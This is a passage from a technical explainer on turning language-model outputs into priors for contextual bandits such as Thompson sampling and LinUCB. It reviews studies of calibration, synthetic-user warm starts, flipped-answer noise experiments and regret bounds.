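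Cai and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the lasting penalty in their bound is real. Safe arms always give a reward of 0.5, and risky arms give 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability. The agent's prior gives the high value a probability of only 1/T², which is one in a hundred million for 10,000 rounds. With a few arms, the agent will probably never try a risky one, so it loses 0.25 in every round if there is a risky arm with a reward of 0.75. The excess loss in this example grows only with the logarithm of T. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, adds that the usual worst-case bounds have no such lasting term because they assume diffuse priors, which ensure that the agent tries every arm often enough.

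These results are compatible with the theorems about full support because the two cover different settings. The classical theorems fix one problem and one prior and let the number of rounds grow, so the data eventually outweigh the prior. The worst-case results fix the number of rounds first and then consider the worst combination of problem and prior for that number. They are the relevant results for an agent with a budget of 10,000 rounds.

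A wide prior reduces this danger, and in at least one well-understood case it adds only a limited amount of regret. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) analyses Thompson sampling when rewards are linear in d features and both the prior and the noise are normal. Apart from constants and logarithms, the Bayesian regret has two parts. The first comes from initial exploration and is of order d·r·√(Tr Σ₀), where r is the maximum length of a feature vector and Tr Σ₀ is the total variance of the prior. The second is of order σ·d·√T, where σ is the size of the noise and T is the number of rounds, and does not depend on how wide the prior is.

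With ten features, r and σ equal to 1, and a variance of 1 in each direction, the initial regret is about 32 and the later regret over 10,000 rounds is about 1,000. Making the prior ten times as wide in each direction raises the initial regret to about 316 and doesn't change the later regret. This is again an average over problems drawn from the prior, so it reflects real uncertainty and doesn't cover a prior centred confidently on the wrong values. For LinUCB, the prior error measures such a mistake. It is the distance between the warm-start estimate and the true parameter, weighted by the confidence of the warm start.

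## How is a language model's knowledge turned into a prior over rewards?

Before the first round, a bandit algorithm needs a best guess at each arm's reward and a weight for that guess. To get these from a language model's text, designers can ask the model for the parameters of a distribution, run the algorithm on synthetic data that the model generates, or have the model score texts offline and fit a prior to the scores. Each method gives a usable best guess, but the weight is harder to get right because it often follows from a choice the designer made for another reason.

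### Asking for the distribution

In *LLM-Prior*, Huang (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 for priors on how often a coin lands heads. He told the model to act as an expert statistician, described the coin in a sentence or two, and asked for only the two parameters of a Beta distribution. Any two positive numbers define a valid Beta prior, and ordinary code can update it. Huang then updated each prior on eight heads and two tails.

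| Description of the coin | Prior | Weight in tosses | Posterior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Beta(1, 1) | 2 | Beta(9, 3) | 0.75 |
| Fair, "quite confident" | Beta(5, 5) | 10 | Beta(13, 7) | 0.65 |
| Biased towards heads, "very certain" | Beta(18, 2) | 20 | Beta(26, 4) | 0.87 |

The best guesses are sensible, but the weights are debatable. Beta(5, 5) gives a 5% chance that the coin's probability of heads is below 21% or above 79%, and most people who are confident that a coin is fair would be much surer. The phrase "quite confident" does not imply a weight of ten. Huang also found that repeated calls with the same prompt gave slightly different answers.

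The test is also easier than the shop's problem, because the prompt already contained the knowledge. In another of Huang's examples, the prompt stated that waits between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser cluster around 55 and 80 minutes, and the model returned a distribution with peaks at those values. The model only had to translate words into parameters, whereas for a new advertisement it has to supply the click rate itself.

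### Why a best guess needs a weight

The weight of a Beta prior, s = α + β, determines how far clicks move the guess. In the opening example, Beta(8, 2), with a weight of ten showings, ended with a mean of 0.55. Beta(0.8, 0.2) has the same initial mean of 0.8 but a weight of one showing, and the same clicks turn it into Beta(3.8, 7.2), with a mean of about 0.35.

However, a very small weight can push the prior toward extreme click rates. A Beta distribution with both parameters below one concentrates near 0 and 1, and Beta(0.8, 0.2) puts more than a third of its probability on click rates above 99%. Thompson sampling would often draw a value close to 1 at the start and show that advertisement. A designer who wants a cautious prior has to check its shape as well as its mean.

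Some designers ask the language model for a mean m and a standard deviation v instead of α and β. The weight is then

s = m(1 − m)/v² − 1

With a mean of 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.12 gives a weight of about 10, and a standard deviation of 0.04 gives a weight of 99. Dividing the standard deviation by three multiplies the weight by about ten, so modest overconfidence in the model's answer causes a large error in the algorithm.

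### Letting simulated users answer

A designer can also build a prior without asking the language model for a distribution. *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge* (Alamdari, Cao and Wilson, 2024) introduced Contextual Bandits with LLM Initialization (CBLI), in which a language model simulates customers.

CBLI samples synthetic users from the range of real users' characteristics. It describes each one in words and converts the description into a context vector. It then prompts the language model to pretend to be that user and choose between two options. CBLI presents each pair in both orders, because the order can change a language model's answer, and repeats the questions. An option's share of wins becomes its synthetic reward for that user. LinUCB then runs on these users as if they were real, and its final A and b become the warm start for the real campaign. When there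 are too many options to compare every pair, CBLI samples pairs at random and stores the outcome of each comparison.

Alamdari and colleagues chose comparisons because direct scores were almost useless. When they asked for a score from 0 to 100 for each message, the averages hardly differed between messages. They also showed that comparisons preserve the ranking under an idealised assumption. If a user would respond to option i with probability p_i and to option j with probability p_j, a faithful simulation that breaks ties by a coin toss picks i with probability

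½ · (1 + p_i − p_j)

The better option wins more often, but the synthetic rewards don't preserve the size of the real ones. Two advertisements with click rates of 3% and 1% would get synthetic rewards of 0.51 and 0.49. If each advertisement has its own A and b, real showings of the better one pull its estimate down towards 0.03, while the estimate for the other stays at 0.49, so the worse advertisement looks far better. Alamdari and colleagues argue that a rank order is enough to maximise total reward. During learning, that holds only if synthetic and real rewards are on the same scale, as they were in both of their experiments.

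The first experiment imitated a charity's email campaign with four styles of message: formal, emotional, informative and personal. GPT-4o invented 1,000 donors and simulated their responses, which determined the true rewards. Over 1,000 rounds, warm starts from GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral-Small cut regret by 14–17% compared with a cold start. A warm start from GPT-4o's own answers cut it by 26%, and a baseline that used only the similarity between the donor's description and the message cut it by 6%. These results show that the other models largely agree with GPT-4o about fictional donors, which is weak evidence about who would actually give money.

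The second experiment used real preferences from a 2020 conjoint survey, which asked 1,970 people in the United States to choose between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines that differed in efficacy, side effects, country of origin and other attributes. LinUCB had to pick the vaccine that each respondent preferred from the pair shown. With 10,000 synthetic respondents, warm starts from the four language models cut regret over the first 1,000 rounds by 19–20%.

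For GPT-3.5, the saving shrank from 19% over 1,000 rounds to 15% over 2,000 and 8% over all 9,855 rounds, as real answers accumulated. When the synthetic respondents had no demographic details, only experiences and opinions of COVID-19 and vaccination, the saving over the first 1,000 rounds was still 15%. Much of the benefit may come from preferences that most people share, such as wanting a more effective vaccine. Alamdari and colleagues warn that badly matched synthetic preferences could in theory do worse than a cold start, and later tests found such cases.

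### How much is a synthetic record worth?

LinUCB adds synthetic and real records to the same A and b, with nothing to tell them apart. In the one-feature version of the shop, N synthetic showings with an average reward of 0.8 give A = N and b = 0.8N, if we ignore the identity matrix. After three clicks in ten real showings, the estimate is

(0.8N + 3) / (N + 10)

As before, the estimate is 0.55 with N = 10. It rises to 0.795 with N = 1,000 and 0.7998 with N = 20,000, while the exploration bonus falls from 0.22c to 0.03c and then 0.007c. A designer might generate more synthetic data just to smooth out noise in the model's answers, but this would also make the algorithm ignore data from its first several thousand customers.

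Alamdari and colleagues' largest runs used 20,000 synthetic records in each experiment, with twenty for each of 1,000 donors in one and two for each of 10,000 survey respondents in the other. Their main comparisons covered 1,000 real rounds, so synthetic records outnumbered real ones by twenty to one. With many features, the synthetic records spread over many directions, so no single direction gets the full weight. The researchers also set the exploration constant to 10, which offsets part of the lost exploration bonus. More synthetic users generally lowered regret in these tests, so the heavy weight did no visible harm, but it would have made a bad prior just as hard for real data to correct.

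Synthetic records deserve less weight than real ones because they share the language model's mistakes. Suppose the model's underlying belief about a click rate is typically wrong by τ, and each synthetic answer adds independent noise with variance σ². The average of N answers then has a mean squared error of τ² + σ²/N. The average of M real showings, with the same noise, has an error of σ²/M. The two are equally accurate when

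M = σ² / (τ² + σ²/N)

For a click rate of 80%, σ² is 0.16. If τ is 0.12, ten synthetic answers are worth about five real showings, but 20,000 are worth only about eleven. The limit is σ²/τ² showings, because more answers give a more precise estimate of the model's belief without making that belief more accurate. The correct weight for each of the 20,000 answers would be about 0.0006. Down-weighting schemes are attempts to choose this weight when τ is unknown.

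Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, measured how useful elicited priors are on real-world estimation problems. Across six frontier models, a prior was about as useful as five samples from the underlying data. If that figure carried over to the shop, the 80% guess should be Beta(4, 1), and the ten showings would lower its mean to 0.47.

### Fitting a prior for each action

In 2026, *LLM-PriorCB* moved the language model's work entirely offline without simulating a population of users. The method applies to problems where contexts and actions are both text, such as recommending films or choosing a software tool to handle a request. The language model estimates the rewards of context-action pairs, and a fitting step turns these estimates into separate prior parameters for each action. After that, the algorithm makes no more calls to the language model. It runs a version of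 LinUCB with a separate linear model for each action and updates only the chosen action's model.

Separate models suit a changing catalogue because adding a new action with its own prior leaves the others unchanged. But evidence about one action does not correct the prior of another. If the language model overrates every horror film, the algorithm has to correct the error separately for each film. Distillation also adds error wherever the language model's estimates are not linear in the features.

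*LLM-PriorCB* comes with a regret guarantee in which a wrong prior enlarges the confidence radius, the distance by which the algorithm's estimate may plausibly miss the truth. In the standard analysis of LinUCB, the radius is a noise term plus the prior error

√( (θ₀ − θ⋆)ᵀ A₀ (θ₀ − θ⋆) )

where θ₀ is the prior's best guess, θ⋆ is the true parameter and A₀ is the starting matrix. With one feature, a guess of 0.8, a true rate of 0.3 and a weight of ten showings, the prior error is 1.6. With a weight of 20,000 it is 71. Apart from logarithms, the standard bound multiplies the radius by √T, so a wrong prior can make regret much larger without stopping the average regret per round from falling to zero. *LLM-PriorCB* preserves this no-regret property. But the standard proof also requires the exploration constant c to be at least as large as the radius, and the designer doesn't know the prior error.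 A value of c chosen for an accurate prior can be far too small for a confident, wrong one.

In tests on MovieLens (film ratings) and GAIA (questions for AI assistants), the method had lower cumulative regret than cold-start LinUCB, CBLI, and language models that chose actions directly from a prompt.

### Are the stated uncertainties accurate?

A language model's 95% intervals can contain the truth far less than 95% of the time, so a designer cannot safely convert them into weights as they stand. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 400 questions about personality traits, public health and the labour market, with answers the researchers had computed from raw data. The models' 95% intervals contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time.

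If errors are roughly normally distributed, 44% coverage means the intervals are about 3.4 times too narrow. A prior's weight is proportional to the inverse square of its interval width, so this prior gets about 11 times the weight it should. At 9% coverage, the factor is about 300.

Stronger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 43% coverage and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reaching 10%. More reasoning effort made the intervals somewhat wider but did not consistently improve accuracy or coverage. In some fields, the errors tended to go in one direction. On questions from an American health survey, for example, the median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%. Stronger models have been released since, so the exact coverage figures may be out of date.

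Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence with conformal prediction, a method that rescales intervals using past errors. On questions with known answers, it divides each error by the width of the stated interval. It then finds a multiple large enough to cover about 95% of these ratios and applies it to new intervals. If the model gives an advertisement an interval from 0.75 to 0.85 and the multiple is 2.5, the new interval extends 0.25 on each side of 0.80, and the weight of the prior falls from roughly 245 showings to roughly 9. To do this, the shop would need a few dozen past advertisements with known click rates, and the new advertisements would have to resemble them. The coverage guarantee also holds only on average over many advertisements, so any particular prior may still be badly wrong.

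A single correction factor will not work everywhere. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient in a set of regressions. The stated 95% intervals covered from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the case. LinUCB can use the same kind of prior, because the standard deviations determine A and the means then determine b. Renda and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so the designer can't simply trust the priors that look most certain.

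Language models are better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could suggest the right direction for different associations, but their moderately informative priors were often too confident. When suggesting weak priors, ChatGPT and Gemini tended to use a mean of zero, which left out the direction they had correctly identified. Zou and Liu tested Gemini on three physics and economics problems that they generated themselves. It gave every active coefficient the right sign and every irrelevant variable a mean of exactly zero, but the magnitudes were inaccurate.

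### Does asking again help?

If a language model's answers are unreliable, a designer can ask several times and combine the results. How much confidence this adds depends on the formula. Huang pools two Beta priors with weights that sum to one, so Beta(1.6, 1.4) and Beta(1.5, 2.0) become Beta(1.55, 1.70), which counts about as much as either prior alone. If the designer treats K equally confident normal priors as independent evidence, the pooled prior counts K times as much as each one alone.

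The answers are far from independent. Zou and Liu found that their errors across coefficients had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between repeated draws, between paraphrased prompts, and between models from the two companies. The average of twenty draws was no more accurate than one draw, but treating the draws as independent would give that average twenty times the weight of one draw.

Much of the shared error came from estimating a feature's effect without holding the other features fixed. Large houses tend to have more bathrooms, so house prices rise steeply with the number of bathrooms. A regression that includes both features needs the much smaller effect of adding a bathroom to a house of fixed size. The language models tended to report the steep relationship, which counts part of the effect of size twice. LinUCB's parameters have the same meaning as regression coefficients, so a designer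 who asks about one feature at a time risks the same mistake. In Zou and Liu's tests, neither a reworded prompt nor an algebraic conversion fixed it.

Priors that are stable across repeated calls can still change when the model changes. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026), nine open-weight models assigned probabilities to 300 American airports as destinations for a described traveller. The most probable destinations settled quickly under repeated sampling. But distributions from different sizes of Llama differed by 0.36 to 0.50 on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Changes to the prompt, such as the traveller's background or the season, moved the distributions by only 0.13 to 0.33. Differences within the Qwen and Mistral families were smaller than within Llama. Upgrading the language model may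 therefore change the priors more than describing a different traveller would.

This disagreement is compatible with the shared errors in the regressions. The airport task requires a detailed distribution over hundreds of options, so models can differ in many ways. The regressions have at most ten coefficients, and the models made the same errors on them, so agreement between models there is weak evidence of accuracy.

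The priors contain real knowledge. Zou and Liu tested this on 1,434 New York house sales recorded in May and June 2026, too late for the model to have memorised them. With twenty sales as training data, a prior centred on Gemini's answers gave a prediction error 5.8% lower than the best conventional prior centred on zero. The advantage fell to 2.2% with fifty sales and disappeared by a hundred. In a further 18 problems, selected from public collections by a fixed rule, centring the prior on a model's answers clearly reduced the error in six and raised it by more than 5% in four. Most of this evidence comes from one small model and measures prediction error, whereas a bandit's prior also determines which data the agent collects.

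## When does a language-model prior lower regret, and when does it raise it?

A language-model prior lowers regret when it ranks the options roughly as real users do. It raises regret when the ranking is wrong and there are too many synthetic records for real data to outweigh. Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Jump Start or False Start?*. They deliberately corrupted the synthetic records that CBLI uses for its warm start and worked out how the damage should affect regret. Two of the five authors also helped create CBLI, so this is not an independent check, although many of the results are unfavourable to the method.

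### From prior error to regret

Let A₀ and θ₀ be the matrix and the estimate that LinUCB has after its synthetic training. After t real rounds the matrix is A_t = A₀ + Σ x xᵀ, and the estimate is

θ̂_t = A_t⁻¹ (A₀θ₀ + Σ r x)

where the sums run over the options chosen so far. Each real reward is r = xᵀθ⋆ + ξ, where θ⋆ is the true parameter and ξ is noise. Substituting this gives

A_t (θ̂_t − θ⋆) = A₀ (θ₀ − θ⋆) + Σ ξ x

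The first term on the right is the mistake in the prior and the second is bad luck in the data. To bound them, we measure a vector v by ‖v‖_A = √(vᵀAv), which counts an error more heavily in directions where the agent has more evidence. Real data can only add to A₀, so the first term contributes at most the prior error,

B₀ = ‖θ₀ − θ⋆‖_{A₀}

An inequality that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues published in 2011 limits the second term. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round,

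‖θ̂_t − θ⋆‖_{A_t} ≤ β_t + B₀,  with β_t = σ √( 2 ln( √(det A_t / det A₀) / δ ) )

where σ is the size of the noise. This is the prior-centred confidence bound.

In the one-feature shop, the guess of 0.8 against a true click rate of 0.3 had a prior error of 1.6. After ten real showings, the prior shifts the estimate by 0.25, and the bound on that shift is 1.6/√20 = 0.35. After 90 showings, the shift is 0.05 and the bound is 0.16. The bound is correct but gets looser, because it uses the full B₀ in every round while the prior's real influence fades.

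To get from estimation error to regret, suppose LinUCB's exploration constant c is at least β_t + B₀. Every option's score is then at least its true expected reward, so the chosen option's score is at least the true value of the best option. The chosen option can therefore be worse than the best one by at most twice its own bonus. Adding up the bonuses over T rounds with d features gives a regret of order

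(β_T + B₀) · √(Td)

up to logarithms. A cold start has A₀ = I and θ₀ = 0, so its prior error is simply ‖θ⋆‖, the length of the true parameter vector. Bayley and colleagues conclude that a warm start has the better guarantee if its B₀ is smaller than ‖θ⋆‖.

### Flipped answers and systematic disagreement

Suppose 70% of people choose the more effective of two vaccines. If we subtract one half from each reward and let the only feature be +1 for the more effective vaccine and −1 for the other, the effect is θ⋆ = 0.2. A language model that simulates these people perfectly also produces records with an effect of 0.2. If we flip a randomly chosen share p of its answers, the effect in the records becomes (1 − 2p) · 0.2, which is 0.08 at 30% flipped, zero at 50% and −0.08 at 70%.

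With many features the calculation is similar. If the synthetic records cover every direction well, flipping shifts the estimate by about −2pθ⋆, apart from random noise and a constant offset, so

B₀ ≈ 2p · √( Σ (xᵀθ⋆)² )

where the sum runs over the synthetic records. In the vaccine example with 10,000 records, B₀ is about 12 at 30% flipped, 20 at 50% and 28 at 70%.

Systematic misalignment enters without any flipping. Let the language model's simulated people follow the parameter θ⋆ + Δ instead of θ⋆. With good coverage the warm start learns θ⋆ + Δ, and

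B₀ ≈ √( Σ (xᵀΔ)² )

More records make this larger, because they increase the agent's confidence in the same wrong preferences.

Flipping is a mild special case of misalignment, with Δ = −2pθ⋆. It weakens every preference in the same proportion, so the options keep their correct order until half the answers are flipped. A real language model might estimate the importance of side effects correctly but be wrong about how people feel about a vaccine's country of origin. It would then rank some pairs wrongly from the start.

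### Results on the vaccine survey

Bayley and colleagues generated synthetic respondents with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, and the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. They trained LinUCB on 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 synthetic respondents and then ran it on real survey answers, with ten runs per condition. The table shows how GPT-4o's synthetic respondents changed regret, relative to a cold start, on one of the surveys, the COVID-19 vaccine survey from the original CBLI study. Negative figures mean less regret.

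| Answers flipped | 1,000 records | 3,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −7.8% | −10.9% | −11.5% |
| 10% | −6.5% | −10.5% | −10.4% |
| 20% | −5.1% | −8.4% | −9.5% |
| 30% | −4.2% | −6.6% | −7.5% |
| 40% | −2.2% | −2.9% | −3.0% |
| 50% | +3.9% | +5.0% | +7.8% |
| 60% | +4.8% | +10.9% | +21.5% |
| 70% | +7.9% | +19.5% | +32.4% |

The prior's benefit shrinks slowly as the share of flipped answers rises to 30%, and the prior becomes harmful between 40% and 50%. A change near 50% is expected if the language model mostly agrees with people, because beyond that point most of the answers disagree with them.

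Increasing the number of records from 1,000 to 10,000 improves the clean result by less than four percentage points but worsens the result with 70% flipped by 24 points. In the one-feature example, 10,000 records with 70% flipped add −800 to LinUCB's running total b, while each real round adds 0.2 on average. The agent therefore needs about 4,000 real rounds to cancel the false preference, compared with 400 for 1,000 records. *Robustness of LLM Initialized Bandits for Recommendation Under Noisy Priors*, a companion paper on the same noise experiments, also warns that adding synthetic data beyond some point can reinforce bias.

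The row at 50% is a placebo. With two options, flipping a random half of the answers turns every record into a coin toss, so the warm start contains no knowledge. It can still raise regret, because the coin tosses lean one way by chance and real data have to overcome that lean. But a warm start also reduces the exploration bonus, which may lower regret by itself, since the experiments used a large exploration constant of 10. The content of the answers clearly mattered on this survey, because the placebo raised regret by 7.8% with 10,000 records, while GPT-4o's real answers lowered it by 11.5%.

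The percentages also depend on an unusual measure of regret. The agent incurs a regret of 1 whenever it doesn't pick the option that the respondent chose. People with the same recorded characteristics often choose differently, so even an agent that knew θ⋆ would miss many choices. If that agent missed 30% of choices and a cold-start agent missed 35%, reducing the cold-start agent's regret by 11.5% would remove about four of the five avoidable percentage points. For GPT-3.5 with 10,000 clean records, regret fell by 9.5%, close to the 8% that Alamdari and colleagues had found earlier over the whole survey.

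### Is random noise really harmless?

Bayley and colleagues also tried replacing answers with random ones. On the vaccine survey, the benefit of the warm start shrank gradually as more answers were replaced, but even with 70% replaced, the warm start did no worse than a cold start. They conclude that uninformative answers are fairly harmless, but that flipped answers, which they use to model systematic bias, can make a warm start worse than a cold one.

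The contrast between random replacement and flipping is weaker than it looks. With two options, a random replacement matches the original answer half of the time, so replacing 70% of the answers flips only about 35% of them. Flipping 35% directly doesn't eliminate the benefit either. Reaching the damage seen at 50% flipped would require replacing every answer, but the experiment stopped at 70%. The experiment shows that a language model can make many independent mistakes before its prior becomes harmful. It doesn't show that random mistakes differ in kind from flipped ones, since both schemes pick the corrupted records at random.

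Bayley and colleagues acknowledge that language models' mistakes depend on context and are correlated, so the tolerance of 30–40% shouldn't be read as an acceptable error rate. For example, a model that is wrong on 20% of all pairs, always because it misjudges the same attribute, could mislead the agent on most decisions where that attribute matters.

### Results without added noise

The other two surveys test whether unaltered answers are good enough. In one, 1,714 American adults chose between hypothetical immigrants who differed in education, profession, language skills and six other attributes. In the other, about 2,100 adults chose between holiday destinations described by six attributes, including July temperature, travel time and how the state had voted for president. The table compares each model's estimated prior error with the change in regret for 10,000 clean records. The ranges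 are 95% confidence intervals.

| Survey | Model | Estimated B₀ | Change in regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | GPT-4o | 44.4 | −11.5% ± 0.8 |
| Vaccine | Llama 3.1 | 46.2 | −10.6% ± 1.0 |
| Vaccine | GPT-3.5 | 51.0 | −9.5% ± 1.2 |
| Vaccine | Qwen 3 | 62.3 | −7.1% ± 1.2 |
| Immigration | GPT-4o | 56.2 | −0.5% ± 1.6 |
| Immigration | Qwen 3 | 56.9 | −0.2% ± 2.1 |
| Immigration | GPT-3.5 | 57.1 | 0.0% ± 2.2 |
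| Immigration | Llama 3.1 | 59.2 | +1.4% ± 2.9 |
| Travel | GPT-4o | 26.9 | −3.8% ± 0.9 |
| Travel | GPT-3.5 | 28.1 | −2.6% ± 0.8 |
| Travel | Llama 3.1 | 28.2 | −0.8% ± 0.9 |
| Travel | Qwen 3 | 28.9 | +2.5% ± 2.6 |

Only the vaccine survey shows a clear benefit for every model. On the immigration survey, none of the four effects differs clearly from zero. On the travel survey, Qwen 3 did worse than a cold start at all three sizes of synthetic data (1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 records), though the interval for 10,000 just includes zero. The other two intervals exclude it.

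Bayley and colleagues write that Qwen's travel results deteriorated steadily as they added noise. But in their figures for 10,000 records, excess regret fell from 2.5% with clean answers to 0.6% with half of them flipped. The intervals are too wide to establish an improvement, but one would make sense, because randomising misleading answers removes some of the misinformation. On this survey, Qwen's answers apparently helped the agent no more than random ones would have.

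The prompt may partly explain this. It began by saying that some states had recently passed policies that weaken democratic principles, and only then asked the model to play a particular traveller. This could have made the model give politics too much weight. Bayley and colleagues used a single prompt for each survey, so we can't separate the effect of the model's beliefs from the effect of the wording. They also simplified the travel survey from three destinations per choice to two, and report that this moved the regret curves by less than three percentage points. That is small compared with an effect of 10%, but most of the travel effects are themselves smaller than three points.

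The reduction in regret can also change over time under the same model name. With 1,000 clean records that GPT-3.5 Turbo generated in January and February 2025, regret on the immigration survey fell by 13.0%. With records generated in September and October 2025, it fell by only 0.9%. On the vaccine survey, the reduction shrank from 17.6% to 7.2%. Bayley and colleagues call this alignment drift. Because of it, a designer who validates a prior once can't assume that a later version of the model will supply an equally good one.

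The size of the drift is uncertain for two reasons. First, the vaccine figures for 10,000 records are identical to two decimal places in both periods, so one set may be a copy of the other. Second, with the older records, 1,000 answers lowered regret on the vaccine survey by 7.7% even when half of them were flipped, which left them with no information. Some of the older benefit may therefore have come from reduced exploration rather than knowledge about vaccines.

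### How well does the theory explain the results?

In each of the three surveys, ranking the models by estimated prior error gives the same order as ranking them by benefit. Many of the confidence intervals overlap, so the order of neighbouring models could easily be due to chance. But if prior error and benefit were unrelated, all three orders would match only about once in 14,000 tries. The orders also match in five of the six cases with fewer records, all except the vaccine survey with 1,000 records, where GPT-3.5 did better than Llama. These comparisons aren't independent, because they involve the same models and respondents, but they support a real connection between prior error and benefit.

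The connection between prior error and benefit doesn't hold across surveys. The travel survey has the lowest prior errors and mostly small effects, while the vaccine survey has much higher errors and the largest benefits. A designer therefore couldn't tell from a B₀ of 45 whether to use the warm start. Bayley and colleagues recognise that the scale varies and recommend B₀ only as a relative risk score within one task. They estimated it by fitting a regression to the real survey answers, which a designer doesn't have before deployment.

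The sufficient condition remains untested because Bayley and colleagues did not estimate ‖θ⋆‖, the cold start's prior error. The condition probably failed even where the warm start worked well. In a linear model of yes-or-no choices with indicator features, each coefficient is a change in the probability of choosing an option, so it can hardly exceed 1. Almost 2,000 coefficients would have to be at that limit for ‖θ⋆‖ to reach 44. Rescaling the features would raise ‖θ⋆‖ somewhat, but probably not enough.

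The one-feature example shows why the condition is so strict. A warm start from 10,000 clean records typically estimates the effect of 0.2 to within 0.005. Its prior error is √10,000 · 0.005 = 0.5, because B₀ weights the mistake by the agent's confidence. A cold start begins with an estimate of zero, which is off by 0.2, and its prior error is also 0.2. By this comparison, the cold start has the better guarantee even though its estimate is much less accurate.

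The simplified regret bound uses the same factor √(Td) for both agents, so it leaves out the main benefit of a warm start, its much smaller bonuses. Adding up the actual bonuses over 1,000 rounds, with noise of 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, gives a bound proportional to about 17 for the warm start and 166 for the cold start. Under this finer bound, the warm start loses its advantage at about 39% flipped over 1,000 rounds and about 16% over 10,000. The simplified condition would rule out a warm start at 0.5% flipped, even if we ignored the ordinary noise in the answers. The finer bound is of the right order of magnitude, but it depends heavily on the horizon.

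Both versions compare upper bounds on regret. A higher upper bound doesn't imply higher regret, and Bayley and colleagues note that establishing how much corruption a warm start can tolerate would require a lower bound.

The theorem also requires the exploration constant to be at least as large as the prior error. With one feature, this means the bonus must be at least as large as the error in the guess. The experiments used a constant of 10, while the estimated prior errors ranged from 26.9 to 62.3. None of the twelve combinations of model and survey therefore met the condition, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to the good results on the vaccine survey.

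### When the allowance for error is too small

*Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) shows what can happen when the designer underestimates the error. It studies an ordinary bandit in which the algorithm receives earlier observations of each arm and an assumed limit L on how far their average may be from the arm's true mean reward. In one simulation, the best arm has a mean reward of 0.6 and the second-best has 0.5. Each has 500 earlier observations, and L is 0.05.

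Underestimating the best arm does little harm unless the error changes the ranking of the arms. If the estimate of the best arm from the earlier data is 0.50, its most optimistic value is 0.55. This is too low but still above 0.5, so the algorithm continues to favor the best arm. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T, and stays below that of an algorithm with no prior. If the estimate is 0.45 or lower, the algorithm chooses the second-best arm in almost every round and its regret grows in proportion to T.

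The damage was smaller when the earlier data came from an algorithm designed to earn rewards. Such an algorithm soon stops choosing an arm that looks bad, so the misleading estimate rests on few observations and has little influence. Asking a language model the same number of questions about every arm removes this protection.

Bayley and colleagues' experiments couldn't produce a failure this severe. In each round, the respondent had chosen exactly one of two options, so the reward for either option also reveals the reward for the other. Their agent can therefore learn that its prior is wrong even while it keeps choosing badly. In the shop, the agent gets no click data on an advertisement it never shows, so a wrong prior could raise regret by far more than the 32% seen on the vaccine survey.

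Prior information about the best arm can also slow learning, even when it is accurate. In *Asymptotically Optimal Problem-Dependent Bandit Policies for Transfer Learning* (2025), an algorithm of the same kind benefits mainly from earlier data that rule out bad arms. Data about an arm lower the algorithm's optimistic estimate of its value, which saves trials if the arm is bad but can delay learning if it is the best. In one simulation, an estimate for the best arm that was 0.001 too high, with an error limit of 0.004, slowed early learning. A less accurate estimate, 0.010 too low with a limit of 0.210, gave an early advantage. Long-run performance was the same.

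### Evidence from other tasks

Outside these surveys the evidence is thinner. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to predict the rewards of options that the agent had not chosen. In the basic setup, each prediction had a tenth of the weight of a real observation. On a news recommendation task, a cold-start agent without these predictions had a regret of 32 after 100 rounds. Regret fell to 26 when the prompt asked how likely a user with a given reading history was to click each article, but rose to 35 when it asked what reward the other arm would have produced. The cold-start agent had learned almost nothing by then, since only about 38 of the 100 rounds offered an article that the user would click, and random guessing among five articles would have missed about 30 of them.

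On a second task, deciding whether to eat a mushroom from a list of coded features, the predictions raised regret from 265 to 295 with one prompt and 365 with another. The smaller increase is less than the regret from eating a single poisonous mushroom instead of leaving it, which is 40. The model's prediction for the same action jumped between −35 and +5 from round to round. All of these results come from one run each, so they suggest that the wording of the prompt matters but can't show by how much.

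*LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) found the largest gains where feedback was sparse, which is where a prior has the most influence. Stronger priors also concentrated exposure on fewer comments. That is efficient if the language model picked the right comments, but it leaves less data for finding out whether others are better.

Good priors can also make results more predictable. *ParetoBandit* (2026) chooses which language model should answer each incoming request within a budget. A warm start, with priors from logged data rather than a language model's beliefs, reduced its average regret by 9–37%, although the smallest reduction was not clearly different from zero. Under tight budgets, the standard deviation of regret between runs was 4.6, compared with 41.8 for a cold start. These gains depend on the priors being directionally correct.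 *LLM-PriorCB*, which does take its priors from a language model, had lower regret on GAIA, an encouraging result outside recommendation tasks.

The four models in the noise experiments are old or small by 2026 standards, and stronger models may agree with people more often. But some of the regression priors that Zou and Liu elicited from newer models also made predictions worse, so the risk remains.

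## How can the algorithm protect itself against a bad prior?

An algorithm can protect itself by collecting some evidence that the prior cannot influence, or by allowing for a known limit on the prior's error. Both protections reduce the benefit of a good prior. Without either, an agent that pools synthetic records with real ones may go millions of rounds without trying the best arm.

### How a warm start can hide the best arm

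*Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two arms and no noise. Arm 1 always pays 0.5. Arm 2 always pays 0.5 + Δ/2, but each of its n warm-start records shows 0.5 − Δ/2. With Δ = 0.5, arm 2 pays 0.75 but its records show 0.25.

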